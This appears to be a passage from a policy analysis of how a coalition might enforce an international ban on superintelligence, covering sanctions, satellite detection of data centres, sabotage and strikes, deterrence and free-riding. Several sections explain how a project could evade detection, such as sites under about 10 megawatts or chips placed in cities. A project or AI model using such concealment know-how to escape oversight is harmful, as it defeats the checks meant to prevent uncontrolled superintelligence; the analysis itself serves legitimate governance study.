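Russia and North Korea have little American trade left to lose, so they depend much more on China. If China joined the coalition and enforced its sanctions, both would lose their most important partner. Without China, the coalition could do little more to them than Western governments already do. But China might join and still not enforce the sanctions. Macdonald writes that China was reluctant to enforce nonproliferation in the past, though it grew more opposed to North Korea's programme in the years before 2019.

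Dependent governments are more likely to yield, but some may still refuse. In the example of the 40 governments, a policy that stopped 31 projects would leave nine running.

### Whether sanctions would bite in time

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program nine years after the first UN sanctions and about three years after the harshest ones. An AI project could finish much sooner. The training run in the earlier example takes 116 days with 100,000 chips, though a government would need more time to gather the chips and prepare.

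Replacing the punishment in the first example with sanctions that cost the outsider 10 a year shows the effect of speed. Assume that the sanctions start at full strength on the first day, end when the project ends, and leave the 30 percent chance of success unchanged. Before the cost of sanctions, trying is worth 16 more to the outsider than holding back, or 232 more if the prize V and the harm H are ten times as large. The outsider holds back only if the total cost of the sanctions exceeds that difference.

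| Chips obtained | Time for the run | Cost of sanctions | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 116 days | 3 | Tries | Tries |
| 30,000 | 13 months | 11 | Tries | Tries |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 32 | Holds back | Tries |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 317 | Holds back | Holds back |

Sanctions that deter an outsider with 10,000 chips fail against a more dangerous one with 100,000. Sanctions and chip controls therefore work better together than either does alone, because a shortage of chips gives the sanctions time to do damage. Real sanctions would be weaker than those in the table, since governments take time to agree on them and the damage builds up slowly.

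An outsider with few chips could also wait until better methods shorten the training run. The coalition would then have to impose sanctions long before the run began to give them time to hurt. The penalties MIRI proposes for merely staying outside the coalition would start early enough, but they would also use up some of the coalition's leverage. The more trade an outsider has already lost, the less it fears further sanctions, as with North Korea.

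A government may also be more willing to endure sanctions for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons. A bomb doesn't replace lost trade, so a government that builds one under sanctions stays poor, whereas a government that expects superintelligence to make it rich and powerful may see sanctions as a temporary expense.

The plan for a coalition of middle powers tries to make sanctions faster and more certain by setting penalties in advance. Each step towards superintelligence would trigger an agreed penalty, from stronger export controls to complete economic isolation, which all members would impose together. The plan's drafters concede that isolation may fail against a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach, because it might accept enormous temporary costs for a chance of total victory. They want the coalition to form early, before any government believes superintelligence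 is that close.

The concession would also apply to a smaller state that held the same belief, though a state with few chips has less reason to hold it. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It normally makes sabotage and force a last resort, but lets governments use them without trying sanctions first when there is too little time for sanctions to work.

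## Detecting and stopping a project outside the coalition

Sabotage or an air strike can work much faster than sanctions, but only if the coalition knows where the project is. An outsider doesn't have to declare its data centres or let inspectors in, so the coalition has to find those centres with satellites, spies, trade records and informants.

### Signs of a large project

A large training site needs a great deal of power, and it also needs a lot of cooling because AI chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Such a site needs a power plant or a large grid connection, and satellites can see the months of construction. Infrared images may show the heat, according to *Verifying International Agreements on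 AI* (2025), though satellite images are most useful when inspectors can visit the suspect site.

Power use can be a weak clue, because a government could generate electricity away from the public grid. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce over a hundred megawatts. New chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, matching the computing power of 100,000 H100s would take only about 12 megawatts in five years, though an outsider would benefit only if it could still get new chips.

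Chip purchases leave records with manufacturers, shippers and customs offices, and researchers are hard to hide too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If a group of well-known AI researchers moved to the same country and stopped publishing, intelligence services would probably conclude that they were working on a secret AI project.

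Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would also offer asylum to anyone who reports a secret project, and to their families. Scher and colleagues expect some staff on such projects to be afraid of what they are building. They also consider cash rewards, but note that governments might see these as paying citizens to betray their countries. The draft encourages members to spy on outsiders but doesn't require it, since fear of superintelligence should be enough motivation.

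### How small a site the coalition could find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the most detailed public study of detection, concludes that satellites can find most data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, unless the owner hides them. The main clue is the cooling equipment. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks odd. Smaller data centres are harder to identify because they use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets.

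The table combines these findings with the chip speed assumed earlier. The larger run is the example of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| H100s | Power | Visibility from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for the larger run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Difficult to hide | 6 hours | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually visible if not hidden | 2 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Resembles an ordinary building | 23 days | 32 years |
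| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost no outward sign | 8 months | 317 years |

A site too small for satellites to pick out could therefore break the draft agreement's main limit within a month, and the coalition can't expect to catch outsiders doing this. It has a much better chance of catching a project hundreds of times larger, because a site that small would need decades to finish it.

Algorithmic progress removes this protection. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need 1,000 in about four years. Koopmanschap and Barten compare supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous system shrinks.

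Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They use production figures to put a rough ceiling on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which offers little reassurance because the larger run needs far fewer.

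The 10-megawatt figure depends heavily on one small test of a computer program that looked for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what size of site the coalition could find, but not the odds of finding a particular site or how long the search would take. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how likely the coalition would be to find a hidden project in time.

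A coalition is more likely to detect a project if it uses several methods. If satellites, informants, trade records and intercepted messages each had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 76 percent. In practice the methods are not fully independent, because a government that protects itself against one will usually think to guard against the others.

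Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal its purpose. Suppose outsiders own 100 large data centres and one of them houses a superintelligence project. If analysts have a 90 percent chance of flagging that one but also flag 5 percent of the other 99, they can expect about five false alarms, and any given flagged site has only about a 15 percent chance of housing the project. Inspectors could find out whether it does in a day or two. Under the draft agreement, a member must admit them within 24 hours of the council's request, but an outsider can refuse.

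### Warning time

Warning time is the time between when a project is detected and when nobody can stop it any more. It matters more than whether the coalition eventually finds the project, because the coalition needs time to gather evidence, agree on a response and carry it out.

Suppose an outsider spends 18 months building a site for 100,000 chips and then trains for about four months. The coalition has 16 months of warning if it notices the site six months into construction, but only four if it notices when the chips start running. A site with 10,000 chips is harder to find, but training there takes longer. If construction takes nine months and training takes 38, the coalition could miss the project for two years and still have almost two years before training ends.

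The coalition might have to act before training ends if the system becomes dangerous while still learning. After training, the coalition has to find every copy of the model as well as the chips, and copying a model takes little time. The figures above are therefore upper limits.

Some secret nuclear weapons programmes were discovered early and others late. Taiwan gave in to American pressure to stop its nuclear weapons work in the 1970s, but secretly resumed it in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, was informing the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988, and the US government used his evidence to make Taiwan shut down the programme before it had a weapon. No military attack was needed, because Taiwan depended on the United States and the warning came early.

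Iraq's nuclear program went largely undetected until after the 1991 Gulf War. When the war began, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty, along with a large effort to enrich uranium by a method that Western intelligence had not expected. Iraq had signed the NPT and regularly admitted inspectors before the war, but they visited only the sites it declared. The war started for other reasons, and without it Iraq might have continued undetected for several more years.

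### What the draft agreement allows

Article XII of the draft agreement sets out what members may do when they find a project. It applies to anyone, member or outsider, who is building superintelligence or "imminently intends" to. Except in an emergency, members first impose sanctions and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these steps fail, they may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its hardware.

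Arms control treaties usually leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written rule can also limit the use of force. A Protective Action must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians wherever practical. Members may not use it to take territory, change a regime or seize resources. They must publicly explain what they are attacking and what would make them stop, and must stop once the threat is gone. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards and can call for sanctions against a member that abused the article.

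These safeguards would restrain a small member more than a large one. A single member can act on evidence it considers credible, and the review comes only after the attack. Since the council decides unanimously, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The version of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It has somewhat stronger safeguards, because its larger council decides most matters by majority and must report each action to a conference of all members.

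The legal basis is also disputable. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies if "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this right to an imminent attack, but far fewer would extend it to a training run that might produce a dangerous system next year. Members can agree to read the Charter more broadly, but an outsider hasn't agreed to that reading and may treat a strike on its data centre as an act of war.

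### Whether the threat of sabotage already deters

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers may already deter each other in this way without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

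Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that builds superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other powers therefore have reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, and a state that understands this has little reason to begin. The attackers would start with espionage, then secretly degrade the training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

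They don't believe a state could protect its project by building it underground. Construction would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of a moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities it would prohibit, and states would break a treaty with no verification or force behind it. The MIRI draft has both, so the two plans are closer than they first appear. They differ more in how long they might need to last. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to last until states can develop more capable AI safely and openly, and don't expect it to hold for decades, while a ban might have to. They also assume that the states in the standoff are rational. They would keep chips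 away from terrorists and small pariah states instead of relying on threats, so their theory is least informative about the outsiders a coalition of great powers would most likely face.

In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe MAIM as an analogue of MAD in which states respond with preventive sabotage. Prevention weakens the analogy, because a state has to act before anything has happened, on its own judgement of what a rival's data centre is for, whereas retaliation under MAD follows a nuclear attack, which nobody could overlook.

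### Red lines, hidden projects and the will to act

A threat works best when both sides know what will trigger it. AI progress is gradual, and there may be no equivalent of a nuclear test. An outsider could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, and no single step would seem worth a war. The draft agreement's training limit provides a trigger, but many existing models far exceeded it without disaster. Few outsiders would believe the coalition would bomb them for doing the same.

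Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and should use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. A coalition could also announce a much higher limit for force than for sanctions. This would make the threat more believable, but outsiders would then know how far they could safely go, and the higher limit might turn out to be too high.

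AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses how hard it is to see what a rival is doing. This is also a problem for Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, in a 2023 article for TIME, that the members of a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that such a plan assumes there is a level of AI progress that others can monitor and at which an attack would still prevent superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think most AI companies are easy to spy on, since their staff discuss their work on ordinary phones and office software. That is plausible for companies that sell products to the public. A military project in a closed country would be harder to penetrate, and a project spread over many small sites would be harder to detect and would require the coalition to strike more targets.

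Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim of secret sabotage may never know that somebody interfered. This lowers the risk of war, but a government that blames its own engineers for the failure has not learned to fear the coalition and will probably try again. To deter anyone, the coalition has to let its victims know what happened, which brings back the risk of retaliation. It could still use secret sabotage to gain time.

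To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states build large data centres far from cities and improve their cyberattacks so they don't need missiles. An outsider that wanted to discourage an attack could instead put its chips in a city, or in the data centres that serve its hospitals and banks.

Wildeford doubts the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone designs a system around it, so the useful task is to make those threats more predictable. This is a fair reply to those who find the idea too dangerous to discuss, but it doesn't show that the threats would succeed.

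The coalition's will to act is probably the largest uncertainty. A strike would do immediate harm, while many members may doubt the danger it is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to accept limited military action once they understand the threat. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals might leave a superintelligence project alone if they don't know about it, don't grasp its importance or think they can still win. Only the first reason would apply to a coalition that had already given up its own most advanced AI, since it would presumably take the danger seriously and would have no hope of winning the race.

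### What attacks on nuclear programmes have achieved

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes on uncertain evidence before. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied the period from 1941 to 2000 and found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, another country's nuclear facilities when the two countries had fought each other before, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies.

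If the pattern holds for AI, the coalition would make convincing threats against hostile dictatorships but would hardly threaten friendly democracies. This makes some sense for nuclear weapons, because a friend's bomb is less frightening than an enemy's. But a superintelligence that nobody can control would be equally dangerous whoever built it, and a friendly country might be harder to stop.

Attacks on nuclear reactors have had mixed results. Iranian aircraft hit Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980 but did little damage. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it.

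Israel's attack on Osirak, in June 1981, is the most disputed case. The reactor had not started operating, and Iraq never got another one that could have made plutonium for a bomb. Defenders of the raid argue that Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, found in 2011 that Osirak was poorly suited to making weapons material and that Iraq had no firm weapons programme when Israel attacked. The raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to start one in secret, with far more money and staff. Inspectors discovered this programme after the Gulf War, by which time Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

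Both sides could be partly right. The raid closed one route and may have made Iraq more determined to take another, which proved much harder to detect. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with a working reactor. Similarly, a strike on a government with only a vague interest in superintelligence could convince it that the technology must be worth having.

Cyber sabotage avoids some of these drawbacks. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, malicious software that made Iranian centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) spin at speeds that destroyed them while their instruments showed normal readings. Outside analysts generally estimate that it wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and estimates of the delay to its program range from almost nothing to about two years. The attack did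 not start a war, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

### Iran since June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites over twelve days. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* concludes that the attacks probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges then running, along with Iran's only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Iran may be able to salvage some of the nearly 4,000 other centrifuges that were not running. Israel also killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists, but Iran has probably trained many more.

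Before the attacks, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months if it decided to. Afterwards they put the time at nine months to a year, according to Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran’s nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged*. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026, and two months of fighting did not change the estimate. This is weaker evidence against the use of strikes to delay a weapons program than it seems, because although Israel hit some nuclear sites in 2026, the Americans mostly attacked conventional forces and industry, according to Israel National News' *US report*.

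The estimate has barely changed because Iran still has highly enriched uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to make. Before the first attacks it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine or ten weapons if enriched a little further. Much of it is probably buried in tunnels at Isfahan.

The attacks can also be judged by whether Iran has tried to rebuild. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had seen no attempt to repair any of the bombed sites since June 2025, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. If Iran has stopped work, the attacks have already delayed it by more than the estimate suggests. But Iran denies that it wants a bomb, and American intelligence agencies believe it ended its organised weapons programme in 2003, so nobody knows how much of the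 inactivity is due to the bombing.

The attacks also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. After the June 2025 war Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which then lost track of the enriched uranium, as Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on 13 November that the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

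The attacks also haven't made Iran more willing to compromise. In July 2026, US intelligence analysts judged that continuing the strikes was unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

In one respect, a strike could do more lasting damage to an AI project than to a nuclear one. Iran makes its own centrifuges, but most outsiders could not make their own advanced chips. If the coalition controlled the supply, an outsider that lost 100,000 chips might not be able to replace them for many years.

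On the other hand, developers save copies of a model throughout training and can store them anywhere, unlike 440 kilograms of uranium stuck in a tunnel. If a strike destroyed a site with 100,000 chips halfway through the larger run, an outsider with a saved copy and another 10,000 chips elsewhere could finish the run in 1.6 years. The strike would have delayed the project by about a year and a half, and the coalition might not know where the run was continuing.

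### How an expected strike makes a state hurry or hide

Andrew Coe and Muhammet Bas have modelled this problem for nuclear proliferation. In their model, one state can invest in a weapons programme, and a second state sees its progress only imperfectly. The second state can offer a deal or go to war. War would harm the second state too, so it attacks only if it believes the programme is close enough to success. The first state therefore has a reason to hide its progress, and the second may attack a programme that is less advanced than it looks.

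An invented example shows what this could mean for AI. An outsider could build openly, taking 18 months if it is careful or 10 if it hurries, or it could hide the work at smaller sites and take three years. The coalition notices open work at once but needs 12 months to agree on a strike, which always succeeds. It has a 40 percent chance each year of discovering and stopping hidden work.

| Plan | Coalition needs 12 months | Coalition needs 6 months | 6 months and a 50 percent yearly chance of discovery |
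|---|---|---|---|
| Open and careful | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Open and hurried | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden | 22% | 22% | 13% |

The percentages are the outsider's chances of finishing. Against the slow coalition, the outsider hurries and succeeds. This is worse than if nobody had threatened it, because a developer that saves eight months by skipping safety work is more likely to lose control of the system. If the coalition can decide within six months, hurrying is no longer an option, so the outsider hides the project instead. Hiding gives it a 22 percent chance, just above the 20 percent at which the outsider in the first example began to think an attempt worthwhile. With the better detection in the last column, the outsider gives up.

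A threat to strike is therefore dangerous unless the coalition can decide quickly and has good intelligence. The draft agreement's two-member council might be quick enough if both members agree. The coalition could also reduce the pressure to hurry by promising not to attack a project that stops and admits inspectors, though what happened to Iraq, Libya and Iran gives an outsider reason to doubt such a promise.

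### An outsider with nuclear weapons

None of the countries whose nuclear programmes were attacked in these cases had nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed outsider can threaten nuclear retaliation for a strike, and the coalition has to decide whether the outsider's AI project is dangerous enough to justify that risk.

Let p be the chance that the project would end in catastrophe if the coalition left it alone, and e the chance that a strike would stop it. Let n be the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war, and N the harm of such a war compared with an AI catastrophe. The coalition gains from a strike if

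**e × p > n × N**

Suppose the project has a 30 percent chance of building superintelligence, a strike would stop it 70 percent of the time, and a nuclear war would be half as bad as losing control of superintelligence. If the coalition thinks the project's builders would have a 90 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they built, then p, the overall chance that the project leads to loss of control, is 0.27, and a strike is worthwhile as long as the risk of nuclear war is below 38 percent. If the coalition thinks the builders would have only a 10 percent chance of losing control, p is 0.03 and the limit falls to about 4 percent.

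A coalition that visibly fears superintelligence can therefore make this threat more credibly than one that doesn't. In Gan's model, where the threat was to resume the race, visible fear made the threat less credible. But one member's doubts alone could weaken the coalition's threat if that member has a veto or the only bases within range.

An outsider's threat of nuclear retaliation is less credible if the coalition includes the United States and China, because using nuclear weapons over a lost data centre would invite the outsider's own destruction. Limited attacks on nuclear-armed states have not led to nuclear war so far. Ukraine has hit many targets inside Russia, including bases for nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, but Russia has not used a nuclear weapon.

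In a related argument about a race between the great powers, Katzke and Futerman suggest that China or Russia might attack an American superintelligence project with conventional or cyber weapons, believing that the war would stay limited. Such an attack would have to come before the system was finished. They present this as a reason not to race, but the reasoning applies equally to a coalition that attacks an outsider, because the coalition may also be wrong to think it can keep the war small.

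The risk depends heavily on what the outsider thinks the coalition wants. The outsider has little reason to start a nuclear war over a remote data centre, but much more if it believes the attack is the first stage of an attempt to destroy its arsenal or overthrow its government. Article XII's ban on regime change and its public statement of aims could reduce the risk if the outsider believed them. Striking a data centre near missile bases or command posts would be far more dangerous than striking an isolated one, and the outsider might build close to such military sites for that reason.

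A single strike is also unlikely to be enough. If each strike carried a 3 percent risk of nuclear war and the coalition needed ten over the life of the ban, the total risk would be about 26 percent. Even a coalition willing to attack once might not do so repeatedly.

Short of a military strike, the coalition could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips being shipped to it, persuade its staff to leave, or offer security guarantees and access to permitted AI services in return for inspections. Cyberattacks and seizures carry some risk of war, though much less than bombing. Persuading staff to leave and negotiating inspections are slow. All four options work better while the outsider has few chips, because each loss sets it back further and the coalition has more time to bargain. If the outsider already has nuclear weapons, a large stock of chips and the factories to make more,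 sabotage could perhaps delay the project, but the coalition would probably need the outsider's consent to end it.

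## Free-riding and who would join

A coalition would not need to stop most outside countries, because they have neither the chips nor the researchers to build superintelligence. They would still benefit if others stopped the countries that could build it. Their governments may therefore free-ride, staying out of the treaty while enjoying the safety that others provide.

### Outsiders that build nothing

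The number of members is a poor measure of how much safety a coalition provides, because an outsider can defeat the coalition's ban only by building superintelligence. If Fiji stays outside, builds nothing and contributes nothing, the ban protects everyone about as well as it would with Fiji inside. But if a country with 100,000 advanced chips stays outside and builds superintelligence, the ban fails however many others have joined.

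Even outsiders that build nothing weaken the coalition, because it has to monitor them. If monitoring costs $50 million a year per outsider, a coalition with 20 members and 170 outsiders would spend $8.5 billion a year, or $425 million per member. With 100 members and 90 outsiders, the total would fall to $4.5 billion, or $45 million per member. The first countries to join would therefore pay more than nine times as much as they would in a large coalition. MIRI expects this to deter small countries in particular, since the costs are large relative to their economies and they have little intelligence infrastructure.

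A member that wanted to cheat could also hide its research in a harmless country outside the coalition, and other members might suspect it of doing so even if it hadn't.

A country can free-ride from inside a treaty too. The MIRI draft lets a small member satisfy Article I by not obstructing enforcement, so it could sign and contribute nothing. The economist Scott Barrett similarly argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that every country with a stake may sign an environmental treaty, but only because the treaty requires too little of each.

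### Why voluntary treaties stay small

A simple model of such treaties has N identical states. A state that restrains itself loses c, and every state, including that one, gains b. Because b is less than c, no state restrains itself alone. If all k members of a coalition restrain themselves, each gains kb − c, so they do so only if kb is at least c. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In this model, the stable coalition is the smallest one for which kb is at least c.

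The table shows the gains for ten states if c is 3.5 and b is 1.

| States that restrain themselves | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

The stable coalition has four members. If one left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining but gets 4 by staying out. The six outsiders each get eight times as much as a member, although all ten states would be better off if everyone joined.

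Stable coalitions achieve the smallest share of the possible gain when that gain is largest. The four members achieve 40 percent of what all ten could. If b rises to 2, full cooperation becomes more than twice as valuable, but the stable coalition shrinks to two members and achieves only 20 percent of the possible gain. Barrett, who wrote an influential 1994 paper on self-enforcing environmental agreements, calls this pattern "depressing".

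Stable coalitions are often even smaller when states can choose how much to do. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) surveys this research and works through a common version in which the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut. Each new member makes the others cut more, so membership becomes more expensive as the coalition grows. In convenient units, each member of a coalition of three gains 2 and would gain the same by leaving. Each member of a coalition of four gains 4.5 but would gain 6 by leaving. In this version, at most three countries join, however many there are and however much damage the emissions do.

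Real treaties often have far more than three members. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 includes nearly every country, though each sets its own pledge. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, but only 37 countries accepted them, and Canada later withdrew. The number three also depends on the formulas used. Harstad describes models in which larger coalitions form, for example because a state considering leaving expects others to follow.

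### When every capable builder has to stop

A ban on superintelligence is a weakest-link problem, so the states that could build it face different incentives from those in the climate model.

Suppose ten states are capable of building superintelligence. Restraint still lowers each state's payoff by 3.5, but now each gets a benefit of 10 if all ten hold back and nothing if any of them builds. If the other nine hold back, the tenth gains 6.5 by doing the same and nothing by building. It can't free-ride, because building would remove the benefit of the others' restraint. But if it expects even one other state to build, it can expect only to lose 3.5 by holding back.

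For capable states that accept the danger, the difficulty is therefore trusting each other, as Katzke and Futerman argued about the race between the great powers. A capable state that doubts the danger is a bigger problem here than in the climate model, because unless the coalition can stop it, the other states have no reason to hold back. Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium currently seems to serve states' own interests only under limited conditions, though they see signs that this is changing.

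Free-riding returns when somebody has to pay for enforcement. Suppose finding and stopping illegal projects costs $100 billion a year. If the United States thinks the protection is worth $300 billion, it will pay the whole bill rather than go without. But if six governments each value the protection at $24 billion, at least five have to share the bill. If five split it equally, each pays $20 billion and comes out $4 billion ahead, while the sixth pays nothing and gains the full $24 billion. Each government would rather be the one that doesn't pay, so each has a reason to understate its concern about the danger.

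The small coalitions in these models would be less of a problem for a ban on superintelligence than for a climate treaty. A climate treaty needs emission cuts from most of the world, but two or three rich states could pay to enforce a ban if they feared superintelligence enough. They would still have to refrain from building it themselves and stop everyone else capable of building it.

Supporters of a ban often point to the shared danger. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, writes that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. MIRI adds that rivals have fought a common enemy before, citing the United States and Iran, which were on the same side in the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul. These are good reasons to expect that many states would want a ban to succeed, but weaker reasons to expect that a state would make sacrifices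 for one, especially if it thinks the ban will succeed without its help.

The Second World War, MIRI's main precedent, also had free-riders. Turkey, Egypt and several Latin American countries stayed out through years of common danger and declared war on the Axis only in February 1945, when the outcome was clear. They joined to gain membership of the United Nations, because the Allies had just decided that states which declared war by 1 March could attend its founding conference.

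### Trade penalties and a minimum number of members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of a treaty that overcame free-riding. Its parties agreed to ban trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. They also threatened to extend the ban to products made with the chemicals, but never had to. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this was enough to make Russia comply. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

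A threat to cut off trade is often hard to believe because it also hurts the country that makes it. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat was believable mainly because the parties worried that production of the chemicals would move to countries outside the treaty. This gave them a reason to stop the trade besides punishing outsiders. Rich parties also paid developing countries' costs of complying, which made it fairer to penalise those that still refused.

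Trade penalties change the decision to join. Take the ten states from the first example, with c at 3.5 and b at 1, and suppose each member's penalties cost each outsider 0.5 and cost the members nothing. Assume also that members keep restraining themselves once the treaty is in force.

| Other states already in | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out, no penalties | Gain from staying out, with penalties |
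|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

Without penalties, a state always does better by staying out. With penalties, it does better by staying out if fewer than five others have joined and by joining if more than five have, and the advantage of joining grows with the coalition. Barrett, who analysed such sanctions in a 1997 paper, compares this to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing. The coalition can therefore grow to include every state, or fail to form because each state waits for the rest.

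A minimum participation clause gives states less reason to wait for others to join first. If the obligations begin only when six states have joined, the first five lose nothing by signing, and the sixth brings into force a treaty that is worth 2.5 to it. The remaining four then do better by joining too. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, which required at least eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

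Such a clause can also give one country a veto. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, and Russia obtained European support for joining the World Trade Organization before it ratified. A superintelligence treaty that required both the United States and China would give each the same bargaining power.

### Climate clubs

The Montreal penalties applied to a narrow group of products. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) examines what happens if countries that limit their carbon emissions put a small tariff on all imports from countries that don't. He divides the world into 15 regions and calculates which would join such a club at different tariff rates, assuming each cares only about its own economic welfare.

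In one example, the United States is deciding whether to join a group that has agreed on a carbon price of $25 a ton and already includes all other high-income countries. If members put no tariff on outsiders, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 percent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of the gain from joining comes from tariffs it can then impose on countries still outside, so the incentive to join would shrink as those countries joined.

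The tariff needed to make regions join depends on how much the club asks of them.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All join at a tariff of about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | All join at a tariff of about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff achieves over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some stay out even at 10% |

Without a tariff, no region joins at any of these carbon prices. At $100 a ton, most regions would rather pay the tariff than cut their emissions that far, because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price but the penalty for staying out doesn't. A club with few members also can't do much damage to those outside.

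A country with no AI developers would give up almost nothing by joining a ban on superintelligence, so a small penalty for staying out might be enough to make it join. A country that expects to build superintelligence would give up what it sees as an enormous prize, so these penalties would work best on the outsiders least likely to build it. They could still indirectly hinder a country that is building it, since each country that joins the ban is one less place for it to buy chips, rent computing power or sell its services.

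Nordhaus also finds that regions that stay out can be better off than they would be with no club, because they gain more from the members' emission cuts than they lose from a modest tariff. Similarly, a country that refuses to join a coalition against superintelligence may still be glad that the coalition exists, and would then have little reason to sabotage it.

### Retaliation and the cost of enforcement

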